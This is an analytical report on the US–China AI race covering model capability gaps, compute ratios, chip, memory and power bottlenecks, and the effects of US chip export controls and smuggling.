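The formula assumes that both sides grow equally fast. If Chinese compute doubled every 12 months, Chinese developers would need 40 months to reach the present American level, and by then the Americans would be even further ahead. Slower growth is plausible if China has to rely on its own chips. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that Huawei will produce 2% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2027, down from about 5% in 2025, even if Huawei makes far more chips than most analysts expect.

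### How far behind Chinese models are

Chinese models trail by much less than 30 months. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have been seven months behind on average, ranging from 4 to 14. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute also put the gap at about seven months in congressional testimony in April 2026, reported by AEI. Dan Wang put it at six to nine months in November. In *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), RAND predicted that China would probably match American models that year, but expected total compute to remain the more important American advantage. By Epoch AI's measure, China did not match American models that year.

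All these figures are uncertain because scores jump when companies release new models. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, describes three ways to measure the gap. Suppose the best American model scores 150 in January, its successor scores 160 in July, and a Chinese model scores 156 in October. The lag is three months if measured from the next better American model and nine if measured from the next worse one. A line drawn between the two American scores reaches 156 in April, giving a lag of five to six months. scaling01 prefers to fit lines to the data, which is probably the fairest method, but analysts who choose another can honestly report a gap half or twice as large.

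Converting a difference in scores into months causes a similar problem. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024. In the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points and four months. At 14 points a year, an 8-point gap should equal seven months. The lag was probably shorter because progress at the frontier has sped up. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored about 152 in December 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 eleven months later. That is a rate of 24 points a year, at which an 8-point gap equals four months.

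News reports often express the gap as a percentage, which is harder to interpret. Bloomberg Intelligence calculated that the gap shrank to 6% in June 2026 from an average of 10–15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3% in October. In April, The Next Web (2026) reported an American lead of less than 3%, citing a Stanford University report. On Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, the top American model had 1,503 points and the top Chinese model had 1,464.

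A percentage of an Arena score means very little, because the zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would reduce the lead from 2.6% to 1.6% without changing any votes. The 39-point difference is more informative. On Arena's scale, which works like chess ratings, it means that people would prefer the American model in about 56% of comparisons. That is a small lead, but Arena voters mostly ask questions that many models can answer well. The difference might be much bigger on a task that only the best model can do.

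The gap between Chinese and American models also depends on which skill is measured. In June 2026 Z.ai's GLM-5.2 reached the top of a global ranking in agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software by itself. A month later American and British government testers examined the hacking skills of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. One benchmark in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity.

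A lagging model can still be dangerous. In Epoch AI's experiments, Z.ai's later GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Anyone defending a computer network has to worry about what the attacker's model can do, even if a better one exists.

### Why the lag is shorter than the compute lead

If compute alone determined ability, a Chinese lag of six to nine months would imply that American developers had only 1.6 to 2 times as much compute. The top American developers actually have about 10 times as much. Either Chinese developers get five or six times as much out of their compute as a simple count suggests, or American developers get less out of theirs.

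Shared methods can explain a large part of this without any theft. Suppose a Chinese developer's compute doubles every nine months, while new methods that reach both countries at once halve the compute needed to match today's best American model over the same period. Together, these have the same effect as the developer's compute doubling every four and a half months, so a tenfold gap in compute produces a lag of 15 months instead of 30.

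Chinese developers may also use a larger share of their compute for research, because American companies have hundreds of millions of users to serve. The table adds these explanations one at a time. The numbers are invented, and other combinations would lead to the same result.

| Assumption | Ratio that matters | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Only compute counts | 10 to 1 | 30 months |
| New methods also double efficiency every nine months and reach both sides at once | 10 to 1 | 15 months |
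| The Chinese developer also uses twice as large a share of its compute for research and training | 5 to 1 | 10 months |
| Distillation and leaner designs also reduce the compute it needs by 40% | 3 to 1 | 7 months |

Distillation is the most disputed of these explanations. A better model's answers are valuable training material because they contain solutions a developer would otherwise have to find through expensive trial and error. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of creating thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect such answers from American models. It also cites a former researcher at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, who said Chinese laboratories use distillation as a shortcut to avoid investing in their own data.

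US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that analysts also see other explanations for the small gap. The number of fake accounts doesn't measure how much a model improved. Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, also takes a minimum amount of compute to do effectively, according to Anthropic. A lab can use it to get close to the original model's level on the tasks it queries, but it is a poor way to overtake that model, and the lab has to wait until the better model exists.

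Leaner designs have helped. DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token, which avoids most of the calculation. Kyle Chan of Brookings told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese companies and policymakers focus more than Americans do on making models efficient.

But efficiency is easy to exaggerate. Early reports claimed that DeepSeek trained its 2025 model for $6 million, though that figure covers only a single training run. The AI Futures Project cites a later estimate of $1.6 billion, which includes the company's servers, and attributes DeepSeek's success partly to chips it bought just before export controls took effect. A rival hoping to repeat the work would still need many of those servers for the experiments that came before the final run.

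A test of these explanations began in November 2026, when, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*, the US government and American AI companies both acted against methods that Chinese developers had long relied on. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, expects the lag to reach up to nine months, which would still be within the range of earlier estimates. If Chinese models fell 15 months behind during 2027, it would be good evidence that rented chips and distillation had kept the gap small. It would not show which had mattered more, because Chinese companies would have lost access to both at about the same time.

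### If China combined its compute

Companies build models, and no American or Chinese company controls more than a fraction of its country's chips. The AI Futures Project used this to explain why it expected an American lead of only three to six months despite a fivefold national advantage in compute. It estimated that Google, probably the American company with the most compute, had about 15% of the world's total, OpenAI 5–10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. In its scenario, China's government combines two-thirds of the country's compute in one project, which has 10% of the world's total against 15–20% for the leading American company.

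Pilz and Khan's figures make the comparison even closer. Chinese compute would total about 2 million B300 equivalents, slightly more than the 1.8 million they project for OpenAI alone. If China combined two-thirds of its compute, as in the AI Futures Project's scenario, the national project would have about 1.3 million. OpenAI would then lead it by about four months of growth, assuming compute doubles every nine months.

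China's government would find it difficult to pool the country's chips. The top five Chinese developers together have only about 650,000 B300 equivalents, a third of the national total. The government would have to take the rest from many other companies, and customers would lose services that run on those chips. The chips are also spread across many buildings, and training one model requires chips to exchange results constantly, which works badly over long distances. They come from different makers too, and software written for Nvidia's chips needs changes before it runs well on Huawei's. A national project could use scattered chips more easily for separate experiments or for running many copies of a finished model.

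About a third of China's compute is abroad, where the owners or the US government could cut it off as soon as China's plan became known. Without it, China would have about 1.3 million B300 equivalents even if it combined everything at home. The United States could restore its 8-to-1 advantage by combining its own compute. But American companies might refuse to cooperate, or take longer to agree than the Chinese government took to give an order. China could therefore gain a temporary advantage, which would matter most if AI had begun to speed up its own development.

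China's option to combine its compute could also limit the effect of a supply shock. A country that loses a third of its chips can supply its most important project by taking chips from less important ones, just as wartime Britain moved food imports away from luxuries. The leading developer might keep all its compute while ordinary users wait longer or pay more for answers.

### American companies with more compute and weaker models

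American companies face the same export rules, can recruit from the same pool of researchers and buy many of the same chips, so comparing them helps show how much compute matters. The companies with the most compute often don't have the best models, so compute doesn't decide everything.

Owning chips probably doesn't decide which company leads in AI. Meta is one of the world's five largest owners of AI compute, while Anthropic rents much of its compute. Yet in November 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and Meta's Muse Wonder at 44 on its Intelligence Index. Meta's score doesn't cover Muse Wonder Full, a larger version of the model.

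Elon Musk's company xAI has a similar problem. Epoch AI listed its Colossus 2 site as the largest operating AI data centre in September 2026. In November the International Business Times reported that Musk had admitted xAI's forthcoming Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Musk predicted that the next version, Grok 5, would overtake Claude Opus 5.5 within two or three months.

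Google is a less extreme case. In October 2026 its Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and three points below OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Mantell and Stewart describe this as the closest Google had been to the frontier since February. Even with its huge supply of chips, Google was competitive but not clearly ahead.

Supporters of the compute argument can answer that total compute is the wrong measure. Meta needs many of its chips to choose posts and advertisements for billions of people, and Google needs them for its search engine and cloud customers. A smaller company that concentrates on one family of models may use more compute for research than a larger company with many other businesses. This is a fair reply, but it weakens the original argument. If the share of compute used for research matters so much, a government can't predict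 the leader from national totals, and a company can partly offset a shortage by changing its priorities.

xAI is harder to explain this way, because building AI models is its main business. It started later than OpenAI and Google, and new chips don't immediately bring experienced staff or well-tested training methods. A company may need a year or more to turn a large purchase of chips into a better model. Rankings also change within weeks, so Musk's prediction might come true, and a handful of companies can't provide a precise estimate of how much compute matters.

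The gaps in compute among these American companies are also much smaller than the tenfold gap with China. With shared methods, as in the earlier example, a twofold advantage in compute gives a lead of about four and a half months. A rival with better researchers or a good idea could close that gap. A tenfold advantage gives a lead of 15 months, which is much harder to overcome. No company has stayed at the frontier with little compute. DeepSeek came close when its R1 model briefly matched the top American model in February 2025, according to The Next Web.

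A developer therefore needs a minimum amount of compute to compete for long, and that minimum rises every year. Among developers that have enough, differences in skill, focus and timing can outweigh a twofold difference in chips. A supply shock that cut a leading American company's compute by 20% would probably not end its lead by itself, but a 90% cut almost certainly would, unless its rivals suffered the same loss.

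### What compute buys when models are equally good

Even if Chinese models became as good as American ones, the United States could run many more copies of its own. Parrack considers this "multiyear lead on compute" the real American advantage, in contrast to a research lead of a few months. Based on a 9 to 1 ratio in computing power, Parrack estimates that the United States could have about nine times as many AI workers in its economy and armed forces.

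The advantage could be larger than that in practice. Suppose China has one unit of compute and the United States nine, and China uses half a unit for research. If the United States spends the same half unit on research, it has 8.5 units left for other work and China has 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. This ratio holds if only one American laboratory does the research. If four competing laboratories each spent half a unit, it would fall to 14 to 1.

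Parrack concludes that the United States can slow down its most advanced AI research for the sake of safety, because it would keep its advantage in compute. The argument depends on security, because if each new American model were stolen, the United States would lose its lead in research, though not in chips.

A shortage of compute has already affected DeepSeek's users. Lim reports that in November 2026 the company began cutting off long conversations for people who don't pay, and that users noticed daily limits and a cap on message length. The model was as good as before, but fewer people could use it for as long as they wanted.

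Nine times as many AI workers would not produce nine times as much, because some work depends on machines, materials or permits that extra software can't provide, and companies will assign AI to the most valuable tasks first. China could also get more from each chip by using smaller models for simple jobs. But if winning means adoption or market share, available compute matters directly, and a supply shock would affect that kind of lead sooner than a lead in models. A country that lost a fifth of its compute would have to run about a fifth less AI the same day, while its best model would be as capable as before.

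## Which input limits AI growth: chips, memory, electricity or factories

In 2026, shortages of chips and memory limit AI growth more than shortages of electricity do, at least for most big American companies. Electricity could become the scarcer input again around 2028, when new chip factories open. China has plenty of electricity but too few chips, and it would have time to fix that shortage only in a long contest.

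### How a binding constraint works

A binding constraint is the input that currently limits the total, so adding more of any other input doesn't help until this one grows. Suppose a company expects to receive 100,000 chips next year and to have enough new electricity for 125,000. It can run only 100,000, so chips are its binding constraint. The table shows what happens if its supplies change.

| Change | Chips delivered | Chips it has power for | Chips running |
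|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 125,000 | 100,000 |
| 10% fewer chips | 90,000 | 125,000 | 90,000 |
| 10% less power | 100,000 | 112,500 | 100,000 |
| 40% less power | 100,000 | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| 50% more chips | 150,000 | 125,000 | 125,000 |

Any shortage of chips would slow this company immediately, but its power supply could fall by 20% without slowing it. If chips became plentiful, power would limit its growth instead. Anyone trying to slow a rival by cutting off a supply therefore needs to know which input the rival will be short of when the cutoff takes effect.

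In practice, spare capacity is often smaller than in this example, because companies don't want to pay for inputs that will sit idle. CNAS points out that a company expecting to run short of power will order fewer chips. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) describes the same behaviour at TSMC, which plans its packaging lines around the number of wafers it can make. A shock to packaging could therefore reduce chip output quite soon, even though wafers are scarcer.

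### Chips and memory in 2026

Power for data centres was the most common constraint in 2024 and 2025, according to CNAS, and chip production replaced it in 2026. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said that "the bottleneck is TSMC's wafer supply, not the power consumption." Wei had asked the cloud companies that use TSMC's chips about this, and they told him, in an answer quoted by Stratechery, that they had started working on their power supply five or six years earlier and now needed silicon first.

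Companies that planned so far ahead may not be typical, and Microsoft still named energy as its main concern in late 2025. But prices and refused orders also suggest a chip shortage. Renting an H100 cost more in spring 2026 than several years earlier, although old chips normally get cheaper as better ones arrive. Nvidia and Broadcom reportedly asked TSMC for more capacity and didn't get it. Customers have booked TSMC's next process, at 2 nanometres, through 2028, as well as a planned factory in Arizona where construction had not begun by May.

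Outbidding phone makers for wafers will also become less useful. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI will take just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86% in 2027, leaving much less to take from other customers. If an accident stopped a quarter of TSMC's 3-nanometre production throughout 2026, AI companies could keep all their wafers if other customers gave up a little over 60% of theirs. If it happened in 2027, AI companies would lose about 13% of their wafers even if other customers got none.

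Memory is also in short supply, and extra wafers for processors would be of little use without it. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25% fall in shipments of phones, computers and other consumer electronics would free about 7% of the world's DRAM, which in gigabytes is nearly 80% of this year's demand for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). But a gigabyte of HBM takes about three times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, so the freed capacity would meet only about a quarter of that demand. Memory makers also have less reason to switch to HBM than they used to, because ordinary DRAM has become about as profitable.

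Forecasts of when the memory shortage will end differ by years. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to last at least until the end of 2027. The chief executive of SK Hynix has said the memory shortage could continue until 2030. SK Hynix makes memory and benefits if customers expect a long shortage and sign long contracts, so the later date deserves some scepticism.

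### Why chipmakers expand slowly

TSMC's investment fell in both 2023 and 2024, just after ChatGPT set off the rush for AI chips. It then rose 37% to $41 billion in 2025, and the company planned to spend $52–56 billion in 2026. Wei said the 2026 spending would add almost nothing to output that year and only a little in 2027. TSMC expects a large increase in output in 2028 and 2029.

Stratechery considers TSMC's caution about expanding rational. Nearly all of a foundry's costs are for buildings and machines, which it has to pay for whether or not orders arrive. TSMC bears the loss if it builds too much, but if it builds too little, most of the loss falls on cloud companies, which lose revenue they could have earned with more chips. Wei told investors that careless expansion would be "a big disaster to TSMC for sure."

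During the chip shortage after the pandemic, customers ordered the same chips twice to be sure of getting some. According to CNAS, manufacturers that treated these orders as real demand ended up with idle factories and large losses. Memory makers were still losing money in 2023 and 2024, so they cut spending on new factories.

According to Stratechery, only competition from Samsung or Intel would persuade TSMC to take more risk. Customers could create that competition by ordering from either company, but getting a chip working on another company's manufacturing process takes years, and few want to go first. Samsung has won some orders from Tesla, which is also having TSMC make the same chips.

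This caution makes the chip supply more fragile. TSMC's 3-nanometre lines are full, and it has even postponed maintenance to get more out of them. After an interruption, it would have almost no spare capacity to make up the lost production.

### Electricity and the American grid

The biggest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expects that to grow by 75% in 2026. Yet its forecast for data centres' electricity use in 2030 hardly changed from the previous year's, at 950 terawatt-hours, about twice the 485 they used in 2025. In *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), the IEA explains that bottlenecks are holding back growth, including those in gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, transmission lines, memory and packaging.

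The IEA raised its forecast slightly in November, to roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). The news site Asianet Newsable reported that the agency still cited slow grid connections and shortages of power equipment, memory and packaging as constraints. Electricity may therefore still limit growth, and the shortage a company faces can differ by location, with enough chips in one state but a wait for a transformer in another.

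Phillips-Robins and colleagues make the strongest case that power matters most. They calculate that finishing a 100-megawatt American data centre a year late would cost its owner about $550 million over the project's life, while doubling the price of its electricity would cost $441 million. It would therefore be worth paying twice as much for power to open a year sooner. But this assumes that chips are available when the power arrives, since without them the owner would have paid for a building it can't use.

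Many American developers are trying to avoid the wait for a grid connection by burning gas on site. The IEA finds that a reliable on-site supply needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre uses. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025. By the time of the IEA's report, only about a fifth of the planned American projects had begun clearing land or building.

Some of the delay comes from rules and procedures, which governments can change faster than factories can make transformers. In *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*, the IEA counts more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects waiting for a grid connection worldwide, including power plants, batteries and data centres. It thinks better use of existing lines and more flexible contracts could let up to 1,600 gigawatts of them connect in the near term.

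Other delays depend on Chinese suppliers. The Coalition for Prosperous America's *America’s AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot* puts China's share of American lithium-ion battery imports at 59%, and estimates that equipment and power shortages are delaying about 40% of planned American data centre capacity. The coalition lobbies for protection from imports, so it has a reason to stress this dependence. But the batteries matter because they smooth swings in the power that AI servers draw, which can exceed half of a data centre's capacity within a second.

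### China's advantage in power and construction

China's lead in electricity generation is recent. In 2000, it generated a third as much as the United States. Liang and Chen report in the technology newspaper Digitimes Asia that Elon Musk expected China to generate nearly three times as much as the United States in 2026 and considered this China's main advantage in AI.

China had about 3,350 gigawatts of generating capacity at the end of 2024, 14.6% more than a year before, according to its National Energy Administration. That is an increase of about 430 gigawatts. The United States added about 49 gigawatts of large power plants that year, according to its Energy Information Administration. The Chinese figure also includes rooftop solar panels, and most of China's new capacity was solar and wind, which on average produce far less than their maximum. If the new capacity produces a fifth of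 its maximum on average, it supplies about 85 gigawatts, more than all the world's AI data centres use.

Manufacturing and electricity supply also reinforce each other in China. In *Power Surge* (2025), the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, attributes roughly half of the growth in China's electricity use since 2020 to manufacturing. Over a third of the growth in industrial demand came from making electrical products such as solar panels, batteries and electric cars. China can therefore make much of the equipment that American developers are waiting for.

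Building is also easier in China. Phillips-Robins and colleagues write that the Chinese government can override local opposition and speed up permits. The United States built an average of only 700 miles of new transmission lines a year from 2017 to 2021, down from 2,000 in the previous five years.

None of this helps much without chips. The AI Futures Project calls the need for energy "downstream" of the need for chips, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues think China has more than enough power and land for every chip it could plausibly make. A rough calculation supports them. Chinese companies have about 1.3 million B300 equivalents in China. Even at five kilowatts each, a high estimate, these would use 6.5 gigawatts, about as much new supply as China added every four weeks in 2024. In terms of the earlier table, China is like a company with power for a million chips but only 100,000 chips.

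Cheap electricity lets China use less efficient chips, because Huawei can match an Nvidia system by connecting more of them and paying a bigger electricity bill. But this also takes more wafers and memory, which Huawei is short of. The AI Futures Project estimates that Huawei's large CloudMatrix system needs about twice as much wafer and memory area as Nvidia's for the same performance. CEPA, a think tank, reports that Huawei was aiming for 600,000 of its best chips in 2026.

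### *Voltcraft* and the industrial view

People who expect industrial capacity to decide the contest think China's chip shortage is temporary. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, takes this view in *Voltcraft*, a 2026 report on AI as a competition between industrial systems. He told the podcast *Faster, Please!* that good models will become widely available, so much of the contest will be over who can build computing power and install it around the world.

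*Voltcraft* estimates that the American side, which manufactures mostly in Taiwan, makes about 20 times as much compute as China, and that the ratio will fall to eight by 2028. China could then meet a third of its own demand. Fedasiuk expects China to produce advanced chips in volume within five or six years. He fears that it will then do what it did with solar panels and electric cars, using subsidies to build huge factories, undercutting foreign competitors and raising prices once they have gone.

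If the ratio of American to Chinese production falls from 20 to eight in two years, it shrinks by about 37% a year. If it kept shrinking at that rate, Chinese production would catch up in 2032 or 2033. But Phillips-Robins and colleagues put Chinese production in 2026 at only 1–2% of the American level, a ratio of between 50 and 100 to one. Starting from there, China would catch up between 2034 and 2036 at the same rate. Fedasiuk accepts that the result depends on whether one counts chips, the electricity they use or their performance.

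The comparison with solar panels may also be too pessimistic for the United States. Chinese companies could buy the machines for making solar panels, then improve them and build their own, but they can't buy EUV machines. Subsidies can pay for many factories using older methods, but they are much less certain to produce a replacement for ASML within ten years.

Fedasiuk wants the United States to get American-designed chips installed abroad before China can export many of its own. He suggests the Gulf, Southeast Asia, Japan and other places with spare electricity, since many Americans don't want data centres near them. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, from the research firm Rhodium Group, concludes that no single Western country can match China's combination of a protected home market and vast production capacity. It recommends that the United States and its partners pool their demand and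 factories. Pooling would also take years, so it is mainly a plan for the 2030s.

### How the outcome depends on timing

The AI Futures Project forecast in 2025 that the crucial years would be 2027 and 2028, which would favour the United States. It agreed that China would be in a strong position if an intelligence explosion came in the 2030s instead. Both judgements rest on an assumption about how soon China can make advanced chips without foreign help. That depends partly on how strictly the United States and its allies control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment. The table also lists the inputs each country would probably be short of.

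| Decisive period | Chinese chipmaking | Likely American shortage | Likely Chinese shortage | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2028 | SMIC, China's leading foundry, is still behind, and China relies partly on smuggled chips | Chips and memory, with power short in some places | Chips | United States |
| Early 2030s, with weakly enforced controls | China makes large numbers of advanced chips itself | Electricity and grid equipment | Possibly none that is severe | China |
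| Early 2030s, with strict controls on chips and equipment | China doesn't become independent until the late 2030s | Electricity and grid equipment | Chips | Probably the United States |

The AI Futures Project thinks the American lead could shrink to almost nothing by 2030 or last until 2035 or later, depending on how well export controls are enforced. It may be too confident that SMIC's progress will follow either path. Chinese engineers might find a way around EUV sooner, or they might still be making expensive chips in small numbers in 2035 even if enforcement is weak.

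The date of the decisive period is just as uncertain. If the whole forecast slipped by the three to five years that the group's later model added for automated coding, that period would begin in the early 2030s, when the group's own argument is much less favourable to the United States. Fedasiuk, who worries most about a long contest, also thinks a short one is possible. He told Faster, Please!, with low confidence, that chips already being installed might be enough to automate AI research and make models ten times better, perhaps before 2028.

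The years that most favour the United States are also the years when it will depend most on a few chip factories running at full capacity. If the decisive period comes in 2027 or 2028, an interruption at TSMC or a memory maker would damage the American lead most. Cutting off transformers or batteries would mostly delay data centres that had too few chips anyway. In the early 2030s, with more chip factories open and the American grid under greater strain, losing transformers or batteries could do more harm than a modest loss of chips.

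## What US chip export controls have done to Chinese AI

US export controls have made compute scarcer and more expensive for Chinese companies, but Chinese models have usually stayed within a year of American ones. The controls are an unusual supply shock because the US government imposed them on purpose, never cut off every chip, and often failed to stop smugglers from bringing in the banned ones. They also began just before worldwide demand for AI chips surged, so it is hard to say how much of China's shortage they caused.

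### How the rules changed from 2022 to 2025

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the controls. Its first rules, issued on 7 October 2022, covered advanced AI chips, the computers that contain them and the equipment for making them. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened these rules, and its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) tightened them again. After the first two sets of rules, Nvidia designed a new chip that stayed just inside the limits.

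| Date | US government's decision | Best Nvidia chip China could still buy legally |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts chips that are fast at both calculating and exchanging data | H800, an H100 with slower links to other chips |
| October 2023 | Restricts fast chips whatever their links | H20, with about 15% of the H100's calculating speed |
| December 2024 | Adds high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more chipmaking equipment | H20 |
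| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20 | Weaker chips |
| July 2025 | Lets Nvidia sell the H20 again, and later asks for 15% of the revenue | H20 |
| December 2025 | Announces that it will allow H200 sales for a 25% share | H200, under licence |

The H800 calculated as fast as an H100, but its slower links were a handicap in training, when thousands of chips have to exchange results. The H20 calculates much more slowly, but it has more memory than an H100 and reads it faster. This makes it good at running trained models, because a chip has to read a model's parameters from memory repeatedly as the model generates an answer.

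The reversals of 2025 greatly loosened the controls for a while. An H200 calculates as fast as an H100, which is more than three times the speed at which a chip needs a licence. But after the H20 went back on sale, Chinese regulators raised doubts about its security and discouraged companies from buying it.

### The rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent an H100 abroad even if it could not import one. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the law firm Wiley traces this to a 2009 decision by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that providing computing power over a network was not an export. The bureau confirmed that decision in 2014.

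The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes much of this gap. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will supply a significant amount of compute to Chinese companies. The rule also covers companies from Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo, and the foreign subsidiaries of all these companies. A data centre also needs a licence if it later takes on such a customer. Data centres that already had Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or risk losing access to future exports. The bureau will judge each application separately. The rule exempts the systems that online shops and social media use to choose what people see.

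The threshold for "significant" is low. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts it at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. Leading developers train models on tens of thousands of chips or more. Companies can't stay under the threshold by splitting a job between linked data centres, because the bureau counts those together.

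To curb smuggling, exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company and the exporter reports the sale. Chip factories already had to presume that an advanced chip was a restricted AI chip unless someone showed otherwise, and the bureau has now removed some of the ways Chinese designers could show that their chips were not restricted.

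The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote this rule, not the Commerce Department, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that Commerce was late to restrict Nvidia exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The rule's effect will therefore depend partly on how energetically Commerce enforces a rule it did not write. The rule also leaves at least one large gap. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

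The next day, China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls and promised countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that a Foreign Ministry spokesperson also objected to America's "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning its attempts to regulate deals between China and other countries.

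But China did not retaliate immediately, and a week later it extended a pause in its own restrictions on mineral exports to the United States. "We do have many options," Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry, said in The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). Zhou added that China was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted. Patience is a sensible response to a rule whose enforcement is still uncertain.

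### Stockpiles and smuggling

Buyers who expect a cut-off can stock up before it starts. TBPN Digest (2025), a secondhand account based on an interview with a researcher at the Institute for Progress, reports that more than a million H20s went to China in 2024 and that Chinese companies ordered over 1.3 million more shortly before the American ban of April 2025. The ban blocked those orders. An H20 has 15% of an H100's speed, so a million H20s equal only 150,000 H100s, although this understates their value for running models.

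Smuggling has probably added much more than that. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China through 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's compute. Criminal cases and news investigations provide evidence for nearly 300,000, about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself. Legal purchases and domestic production therefore supplied roughly 1.2 million, so smuggled chips could make up from a fifth to more than half of China's compute.

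Other estimates give a different mix of sources. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the total at 2.8 million H100 equivalents (range 1.8 to 4.8 million) and attributes most of it to Chinese manufacturers and rented chips. The Institute for Progress had forecast that smuggled chips would make up only 7% of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, according to The Straits Times. These figures conflict less than they appear to, because Epoch AI's total seems to leave out rented chips and the share of smuggled chips falls as other sources grow.

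Customs records provide some of the best evidence of chip smuggling. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz finds that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Nanos and colleagues find that China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan does, because China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where the server was shipped. If a Taiwanese server reaches China through Malaysia, China records an import from Taiwan, but Taiwan records an export to Malaysia.

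Much of that trade is legal, since the customs category also includes ordinary servers that need no licence. But servers reaching China from Malaysia and Indonesia are suspiciously expensive, averaging $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than ordinary ones cost. Nanos and colleagues put the value of this trade in 2026 at $11 billion or more. At $400,000 per server, $11 billion would buy 27,500 servers, or 220,000 chips if each held eight.

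In *Covert Compute*, a report for the research organisation C4ADS, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records to identify universities among the likely recipients of restricted Nvidia chips. Kondi also followed shipments through Southeast Asia and examined who owns a $4.6 billion chip importer that US officials were already investigating.

Enforcement has been cheap compared with the trade it is supposed to stop. The AI Futures Project complained in 2025 that the bureau's budget was only $200 million and thought a few hundred million more could decide the race. The new rule has already had some effect without any prosecutions. According to Nanos and colleagues, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks suspended loans for some data centres there. If better enforcement had kept out all the smuggled chips in Epoch AI's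 middle estimate, China would have lost a third of its compute, which is a little over five months of growth if compute doubles every nine months.

### How much of the shortage the controls explain

The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that Chinese companies pay about 60% more for compute than they would without export controls. At that price, a company gets about 63% as much compute for the same money, which sets it back by about six months of growth.

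Chinese companies' lower spending, about a quarter of the American level, has a bigger effect than the higher prices they pay. Together, the differences in spending and price (4 × 1.6) give American companies 6.4 times as much new compute, a lead of about 24 months. With equal prices, American companies would still have had 4 times as much, a lead of 18 months, so on these figures the controls explain a quarter of the lead.

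That estimate is probably too low, because companies can't spend money on chips that nobody will sell them. Without the controls, Alibaba or ByteDance might have ordered far more from Nvidia. But the controls don't explain all of the difference in spending, since American companies also earn more from AI and raise money more easily.

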